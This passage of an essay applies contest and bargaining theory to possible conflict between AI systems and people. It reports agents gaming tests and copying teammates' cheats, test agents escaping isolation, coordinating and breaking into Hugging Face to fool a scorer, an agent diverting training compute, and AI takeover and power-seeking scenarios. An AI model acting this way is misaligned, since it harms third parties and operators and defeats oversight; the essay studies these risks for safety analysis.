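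The model also treats the 5,000 as a one-time gain, although captured power stations would keep producing electricity. A return of just 0.06 percent on 5,000 in the time one trade takes would give the attacker 3 each time without trading. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if a side values each trade 1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 300. The argument is much stronger if the two sides make thousands of trades a day, or if an attack would destroy most of what the attacker wanted.

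Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails if people have nothing left to sell. They hope comparative advantage will keep human work valuable, but this depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of chips could give people food and energy in exchange for looking after its servers, but one short of energy would see people as competitors for it. The trade also must have no known end date, because neither side would have a reason to cooperate in a round it knew was the last, and so neither could trust the other in the round before.

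Some studies link trade to peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In those cases, though, neither side could have replaced the other's work with its own at almost no cost.

### Would AI systems respect property?

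The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that it matters more whether future machines obey the law than whether they share our values. Someone choosing a country to retire to asks whether its citizens will leave a pensioner's savings alone, not whether they have the same tastes. If machines used the same laws to keep peace among themselves as they used with us, they would have a reason to protect those laws, which would also protect our savings.

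Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI, makes the related argument that people with conflicting aims mostly work, trade and go to court because overthrowing the legal system is expensive and dangerous. He argues that AI systems with many different goals would be in a similar position. An AI that helped strip people of their property might also worry that other AI systems would later do the same to it.

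Critics reply that a legal system can protect some owners while taking property from others. AI systems could agree to respect each other's property but take people's, just as colonial governments enforced contracts among settlers while seizing land from the people who already lived there. AI systems could easily tell people and machines apart, so taking from people need not signal that any AI system's property is at risk.

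A historical account that Salib and Goldstein quote supports both sides of this dispute. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Anyone who had lent money to an arrested merchant lost it, so foreign traders became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchants. The seizures harmed trade well beyond their victims, as Hanson and Barnett would expect, but the Inquisition carried them out anyway.

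The case for relying on law looks strongest while people and AI systems own shares in the same companies, owe each other money and use the same courts, because separating human property from the rest would then be costly. It looks weaker if AI systems come to run the courts and the police, because they could change the law instead of breaking it.

### A longer future

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on both sides having a long future in which to trade. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas have shown that a longer future can also favour fighting, because rivals who stay at peace must keep spending on arms every year, while a victor may never have to buy arms again.

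Suppose the two sides own 100 between them each year. To keep the peace, each spends 25 on arms and has 25 left. If they fight in the first year, they still spend 50 on arms, and the war destroys another 40. Each side has an even chance of taking the remaining 10, and the winner owns the full 100 every year after that and needs no arms.

| Years ahead | Each side's payoff from armed peace | Each side's expected payoff from war |
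|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 55 |
| 10 | 250 | 455 |

Both would do even better if they disarmed and each kept 50 a year. But a side that secretly kept a few weapons could then take everything, so this is another commitment problem.

Powell finds the same effect when deterring a rival is expensive. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, might drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. The United States paid for deterrence for decades without attacking, so this pressure does not always lead to war. People who had to monitor a dangerous AI forever would feel a similar pressure to get rid of it, and an AI that had to keep guarding against shutdown would have a similar reason to disempower them. A long future therefore favours peace only if each year of peace, after paying for arms and monitoring,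 is worth more than a year after a fight, allowing for the chance of losing.

### A much larger prize

Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that AI could make conflict less attractive by greatly increasing the resources to be divided. If resources grew a thousandfold, almost any reasonable division would make everyone far richer than today. Getting 90 percent instead of half would then matter much less than making sure the growth happened.

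Suppose two rivals have half a unit of resources each, and peace would bring each of them 500. One could try to take 900 instead, but if it failed it would be left with its original half unit. If it values every doubling of its resources equally, which economists represent with a logarithm, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 8 percent. If it values every additional unit equally, that threshold rises to about 44 percent.

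Drexler's argument works much better for people and governments than for an AI that always wants more paperclips. Drexler notes that more resources do less to satisfy people who want to outrank others, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. The argument also assumes that one side can be wealthy without threatening the other's security. Drexler thinks defences could ensure this, but leaves the case for it to other work.

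Growth could still help the weaker side a lot. At $k = 9$, people can expect only 1 percent of the prize from fighting, but 1 percent of 100,000 is 1,000, ten times the 100 they own today. But if the same technology raised the AI's cost advantage to 99, their expected payoff would fall to 0.01 percent of the prize, or 10. They would be poorer than they are today despite the thousandfold growth, unless the AI offered them more than it had to.

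### Could AI systems keep promises better than states?

In the two-prize example, peace failed because the AI could not guarantee what it would do later. States have the same difficulty, since no court can force a future government to keep a treaty. But *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that AI systems could commit themselves through further training, or by handing decisions to a successor trained to keep the agreement, and that others could check this using tools that examine a model's inner workings. If people could verify that the AI would leave them 0.7 of the second prize, they would have no reason to fight over the first.

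In the model, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, can make promises that depend on each other's promises. For example, Alice might commit to demanding everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise to insisting on at least half and fighting if they disagree. Such rules could prevent many conflicts, because each side could offer to be generous only if its rival was generous too.

Firm commitments can also cause a fight. Suppose that at $k = 9$ the AI binds itself to accept no less than 95 and people bind themselves to accept no less than 10. Each demand is within the bargaining range, but together they add up to 105, so the two sides fight, and the AI expects 81 and people expect 1. Each side may hurry to commit first, or refuse to find out what the other has committed to so that it cannot be pressured. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* therefore does not assume that the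 two systems will make compatible demands.

One reader's comment proposes making clashes damaging but not fatal. If two systems both insist on 51 percent of the prize, each could destroy part of the other's share in proportion to how far its own share fell short of that demand. In the reader's example, both end up with 47 percent, so the disagreement destroys 6 percent of the prize instead of starting a war.

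The model ignores private information and assumes that commitments are fully believable, which is a strong assumption for systems whose developers cannot yet explain their behaviour. It also leaves out the choices of human developers. Two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's programs, but they could not inspect a person in this way. A company that promises to keep an AI running can change its mind or replace its managers, and Salib and Goldstein point out that under present law an owner may break such a promise without penalty. An AI may therefore find it easier to reach a reliable agreement with another AI than with people, and that agreement could cover how to divide what people own.

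## Whether AI systems behave like the contestants in the models

The players in a Tullock contest are separate rivals, but AI systems would no longer be if they agreed among themselves on how to divide what people own. The players also care only about their own winnings, spend their own resources on competing, and calculate how much to spend. This is a fair description of a firm seeking an import licence. There is now some evidence on how well it describes AI systems, although very little of it comes from contests.

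### When nine rivals act as one

Ten equal rivals for a prize of 100 spend 90 between them at $r = 1$. If nine of them join forces against the tenth, the contest has only two sides, which spend 25 each, so the total falls to 50. Each alliance member's expected gain rises from 1 to about 2.8, while the tenth player's rises from 1 to 25 because it now has only one opponent.

The alliance has to act as a single player to get this result. Suppose its members agree to share the prize equally, but each decides for itself how much to spend. Each member then gets only a ninth of whatever its spending wins, so the members free-ride, like firms in a joint lobbying campaign. The nine together spend 1, the tenth player spends 9, and the alliance wins one time in ten. Its members can expect to gain 1 each, the same as without an alliance.

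Dividing the winnings can cause even more trouble. The economists Joan Esteban and József Sákovics analysed alliances whose members must fight one another for the prize after winning it. With a prize worth 100, nine equal rivals would spend about 89 in that second contest. Winning the first contest is therefore worth only about 11 to the alliance, compared with 100 to its opponent. Even if the members coordinate perfectly in the first contest, each can expect to gain only about 0.01.

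| How the nine behave | The nine spend | The tenth spends | Chance that the nine win | Each of the nine expects | The tenth expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete separately | 81 | 9 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| Act as one and share equally | 25 | 25 | 50% | 2.8 | 25 |
| Share equally, but choose effort separately | 1 | 9 | 10% | 1 | 81 |
| Act as one, then fight over the winnings | 1, and 89 more if they win | 9 | 10% | 0.01 | 81 |

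Copies of a single AI system could avoid both problems. If the system wants as many paperclips as possible, it doesn't matter which copy makes them. Each copy then values a victory at the full 100, however they divide the work and the energy, and they have nothing to fight over afterwards.

But copies of a system don't necessarily share the same goals. Suppose developers train a system to get the highest possible score on whatever task it is given. Two copies with different tasks then have different goals, and they become rivals if both need the same computing time.

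The effect of extra AI copies on people depends on how the cost of effort rises. If each unit of effort costs the same however much one player makes, nine copies acting as one are no stronger than a single AI, and people can expect 25 against either. In practice, each further unit may be harder for a single copy, perhaps because it can do only so much work in a day. If the cost is the square of the effort, people can expect 37.5 against one AI but only about 16 against nine copies, because the copies can share the work.

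### Cheating that spreads

Contest models also assume that players respond to the prize, the cost of effort and what their rivals spend. AI agents respond to other things as well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Agents were told not to get round the tests and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

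Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Cheats spread even after they were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. Of the warned agents, 20 percent cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the system had already accepted it.

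Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends a good deal on the task. It also depends on the model, as agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

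A calculating player might copy a cheat too, because a teammate's code saves it the work of finding out how to pass. In a contest model, this would be a fall in the cost of effort. Vaid accepts that this may be part of the explanation, but thinks that agents also treat an accepted cheat as permission. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent even though the code was the same, so the agents were responding to more than the code. Still, 68 percent is high for players who have just learned that the cheat brings a penalty.

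These agents were not competing for a prize, since one agent's pass took nothing from another. But their decisions were linked, and that matters for contests. Suppose 100 AI systems each have a 1 percent chance of trying to seize some computing power. If they decide independently, more than three of them will try only about 2 percent of the time. If the rest can see the first attempt and copy it at rates close to those in Vaid's teams, one attempt could turn into dozens. Nobody seems to have tested whether attempts to seize resources spread like this. If they do, people would face either no opponents or many at once, and defences built for the average number would often be too weak.

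### Spending somebody else's money

An AI agent often works with money or computing time that belongs to its operator. If it has no use for what is left over, it has no reason to save any. Suppose two companies each give an AI a budget of 60 and tell it to win a contract worth 100, in a Tullock contest with $r = 1$. If each AI were spending its own money, it would spend 25. But given their instructions, neither gains anything by saving, so each spends all 60, and the total of 120 is more than the contract is worth. The result that rational players never spend more than the prize is worth on average assumes that they would be better off staying out and keeping their money.

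The companies can correct this by choosing smaller budgets. If each expects both AIs to spend whatever they receive, the companies are in an ordinary Tullock contest, and each will set a budget of 25. The standard model may therefore describe the operators quite well even when it does not describe their AI systems. It would fail again if an AI could obtain resources that no operator had budgeted for.

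An AI may also face losses of its own. A break-in takes time away from its task, and a failed attempt may lead its operator to shut it down. How large these losses are depends on what the AI wants and what it expects to happen, so the price of a machine-hour is a poor guide to them.

A contestant with a fixed budget does give something up when there are several things to win, because a unit spent on one can't be used on the others. Economists study this with the *Colonel Blotto game*, in which two players divide fixed forces among several battlefields and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) traces the game to a 1921 paper by the mathematician Émile Borel. A complete solution for players with unequal forces came only in 2006.

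Suppose an AI and people each have 100 units to divide among three data centres, and the side that puts more units into at least two of them wins. A split of 34, 33 and 33 loses to 50, 50 and 0, which in turn loses to 0, 51 and 49. If one side always uses the same split, the other can find one that beats it, so both have to be unpredictable. The example in which people could lock only one of a room's two doors was a small game of the same kind.

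Both sides always spend everything in this game, so inequality between them doesn't discourage spending as it does in a Tullock contest. The weaker side may do best to concentrate its forces, and Dagaev and colleagues cite experiments in which people with smaller budgets left some battlefields empty. This game seems a better model than the Tullock contest for an AI with a fixed allowance and many possible targets. Under it, people have to decide where to spend on defence rather than how much.

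### How language models play

People usually overspend in laboratory contests, but hardly anyone has checked whether language models do. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared models with people in strategic games and found no published comparison for Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. None seems to have appeared since.

Teo expects AI models to make fewer of the human mistakes in well-known games. People have to work out what to do and take shortcuts, while a model's training data may include a textbook solution. If this is right, a model told that it is in a Tullock contest for 100 against one rival would spend 25. It might do much worse in a real struggle over a data centre, which does not come with a description that matches a textbook. Teo expects models to make mistakes in unfamiliar games too, but different ones from people's.

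*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) is the closest test so far. It describes its game as one of resource allocation, but the payoff formula is that of a Tullock contest with $r = 1$. In one version, two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. In equilibrium each would bid 0.5, so together they would use up half the resource's value.

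When the prompt told agents to maximize their profit in the current round only, their bids settled at the equilibrium. Another prompt told them that they would play ten rounds and that everyone would make more money if everyone bid less. It suggested signaling this with a low bid and punishing an opponent who took advantage. In one game the bids fell to 0.1 and 0.2 after the first round. The agent that bid 0.1 got only a third of the prize, but its profit rose from 0.50 to about 0.57 because it spent much less. It kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that each agent would make 0.90 if the other matched it. Together they would then spend only a tenth of the prize's value.

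That prompt gives the agents most of the strategy, so the experiment shows only that they can follow such a plan. Agents that played several rounds without such advice were slow to change their behavior, and the results depended on their first moves. Yao and colleagues also found that larger groups did not reach the best joint outcome when each agent could see only the total of the others' bids. Such low bidding may therefore be hard to maintain when many rivals compete and hide their spending.

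The evidence from ordinary auctions, in which losing bidders pay nothing, is better. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, report that people bid more than this, while most of the models that depart from it bid less. Their main tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. If models were similarly cautious in all-pay auctions, they would use up less of the prize than people do. But losing bidders pay in those auctions, so the habit may not carry over.

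### A Colonel Blotto tournament

Dagaev and colleagues held tournaments in which people and language models played a version of the Colonel Blotto game. Two presidential candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. In the largest tournament, people submitted 207 valid strategies and 26 models supplied another 207. Every strategy played every other one.

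People took all the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, against 4.37 for the models. Many of the models' entries were close to an equal split, which gives each state 11 trips with one left over, and 43 percent of the numbers in the models' entries ended in 1. The most successful type of entry put most of its trips into five states and a few into each of the others, which is enough to win a state that the opponent has abandoned.

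The best models did much better than the models' average, which smaller and older models brought down. A win was worth one point and each strategy played 413 matches, so the published scores imply that people averaged about 238 points and models about 175. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291 and GPT-5 277. All three beat the average human contestant in 2025, and most of those contestants were volunteers who had studied science, mathematics, computing or economics. The top human entry scored 357. People's higher average is weak evidence about newer models, and it does not show that people would beat a strong AI at this game.

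Neither the people nor the models played quite as the theory assumes. In a game with no safe strategy, a good player should consider who the opponents are, but people hardly changed their entries when the models joined. A contest between two players who follow habits may be much more predictable than one between two who randomize, and the side that learned the other's habits first would have an advantage that you couldn't find by measuring its forces.

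### Attack or hold back

In a contest, players decide how much to spend. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tests the earlier decision of whether to fight at all. In each round, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes are attacking while the other does nothing, peace, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacks. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played four versions of the game 20 times, for 320 games in total.

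| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two agents, told there will be ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents that can send each other messages | 43% |

The versions differ as theory would suggest. A third agent gives everyone another possible attacker. A known last round undermines restraint from the start, which is why Salib and Goldstein's trades must have no known end date. Messages helped even though nobody had to keep a promise.

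The timing of the attacks fits that reasoning less well. Agents that know which round is last should attack at once, but they kept the peace for 1.7 rounds on average. In the version with two agents and no known end, almost every attack came in the first round. Chupilkin gave the agents only a ranking of the outcomes, without numbers, so we cannot say whether 65 percent is too many attacks or too few. There is also no human rate to compare it with, because all the players were models.

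Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and compared them with human results from earlier studies. In competitive games the models played much alike, and often close to what theory recommends. In the prisoner's dilemma they differed widely. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 percent, while people cooperate in about 37 percent of one-shot games.

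The models also differed in how they treated the last of ten rounds, when nobody can punish a betrayal. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in such a round, but Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth. A rival would have learned almost nothing about its final move from watching the first nine rounds.

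New versions of a model can behave very differently from old ones. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 percent. So a settlement with one version of an AI may not hold after an upgrade, even if the new version is no stronger.

Affonso's and Chupilkin's results seem to conflict over games with a known end, since all of Chupilkin's ended in an attack. Different rules may explain this. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player betrayed in an early round can respond in the next one, whereas in Chupilkin's game an attack is final and one attacker is enough to end the peace. A struggle for control between an AI and people could resemble either game, depending on whether the loser would get another chance.

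Together, these experiments suggest that contest theory may be better at predicting how well AI systems compete than whether they choose to compete. Competitive skill varied little between AI models, but willingness to cooperate varied with the developer, the version and the rules of the game.

### Trying without a chance of winning

An earlier essay by Carlsmith, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes that an AI attempts a takeover only if it sees some realistic chance of success. The entry threshold in a contest with a fixed cost rests on a similar idea. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, drops this assumption and allows that an AI might seek power even when doing so serves none of its goals.

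Taylor gives two ways this could happen. The first is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward in training. It could leave a model with a habit of acquiring access or resources even when they are no longer useful. The second is "persona selection". Anthropic describes language models as something like actors who can play a vast range of characters, including the helpful assistant. A model that took on the character of a power-hungry machine might seek power whether or not the plan made sense.

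Such a model could still be dangerous because AI abilities are uneven. A model may be excellent at tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer system, but poor at judging whether the break-in helps with a larger plan. It could then succeed at each step of a plan that was never going to work.

The contest with a fixed cost illustrates the difference. Suppose that the prize is 100, the AI has to spend 64 before it can fight, and each unit of effort costs it ten times what it costs people. If it fought, it would win about 9 percent of the time and lose about 63 on average. An AI that calculates its expected return stays out, and people keep the whole 100. If the AI fights anyway, people keep about 83 on average, because they will probably win but have to spend something on defence and might lose.

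The damage could also be much greater than the model implies, because the model includes only what the sides spend and who gets the prize. If an AI disabled a hospital's computers as the first step of a hopeless plan to take over a country, the model would leave out the harm this caused.

Defences that work by making an attack unprofitable would not deter this kind of player, although they might still stop the attack. Taylor therefore puts more weight on "option control", which means limiting what an AI can do instead of relying on its motives. Taylor also expects this danger to arrive earlier than the danger from AI systems that seek power rationally, because it requires only the ability to carry out the steps.

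The argument rests on scenarios, which show that such behaviour is possible but not that it is common. People have behaved similarly in the laboratory, spending money to win a prize worth nothing. Experimenters could cheaply test whether language models have learned a similar tendency by offering them the same prize.

### The July break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They relied on AI tools to read most of the material, and warn that these tools were often unreliable, so their numbers are estimates.

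OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway by fooling the automatic scorer. METR concludes that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

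This is a fairly good example of instrumental convergence, because agents with many different tasks sought the same thing, which would have helped with all of them. It is a poor example of a contest for resources. Hugging Face had good reason to keep intruders out, so attacker and owner were rivals. But the agents were not rivals of one another, because information about the scorer would not run out if 1,200 agents used it instead of one. The agents also used OpenAI's computing time rather than resources of their own.

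A model of selfish players would predict free riding, because the information would have helped all the agents. But METR found a lot of cooperation. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to learn something for the group. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents with exactly the same task sometimes formed teams.

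Selfish calculation may explain a little of this, since some of the agents that took risks believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had less to lose. The agents' similarity may explain more. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model, which the company did not intend to release. Agents running on the same model may be quick to cooperate even when each has its own task, though neither report tests this. A forecaster who treated the agents as 1,200 separate players would have expected far less coordination than METR found.

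The agents also misjudged the value of the attack. According to METR, they had worked out within hours how to produce answers that the scorer would mark as correct. They did not use those answers because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so the simple cheat would have worked. The agents therefore spent days pursuing a prize they could already have had. This partly fits Taylor's description, since they carried out difficult steps in a plan they had misjudged. But their goal was a score, and METR does not suggest that they sought power for its own sake.

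Writers on AI risk disagree about what to conclude from the summer's incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) treats them as cases of AI systems that coordinated to cheat, acquired resources and internet access, and sacrificed themselves for the group. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the attack and argues that the idea may be too vague to have predicted anything. Arepo has a point, because almost any theft could count as support for the thesis that agents seek useful things, which did not predict how many agents would join, how much effort they would make or when they would stop.

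ROME, an agent linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, would fit a contest more closely. It reportedly diverted computing power while its developers were training it. A processor busy with one job is not available for another, so if the reports are right, the AI and its developers were rivals for a fixed resource. They would still not have been fighting over it unless the developers noticed and tried to stop the diversion. The case would be evidence for instrumental convergence only if the AI took the computing power because it helped with some further goal, and we cannot tell that from the diversion alone.
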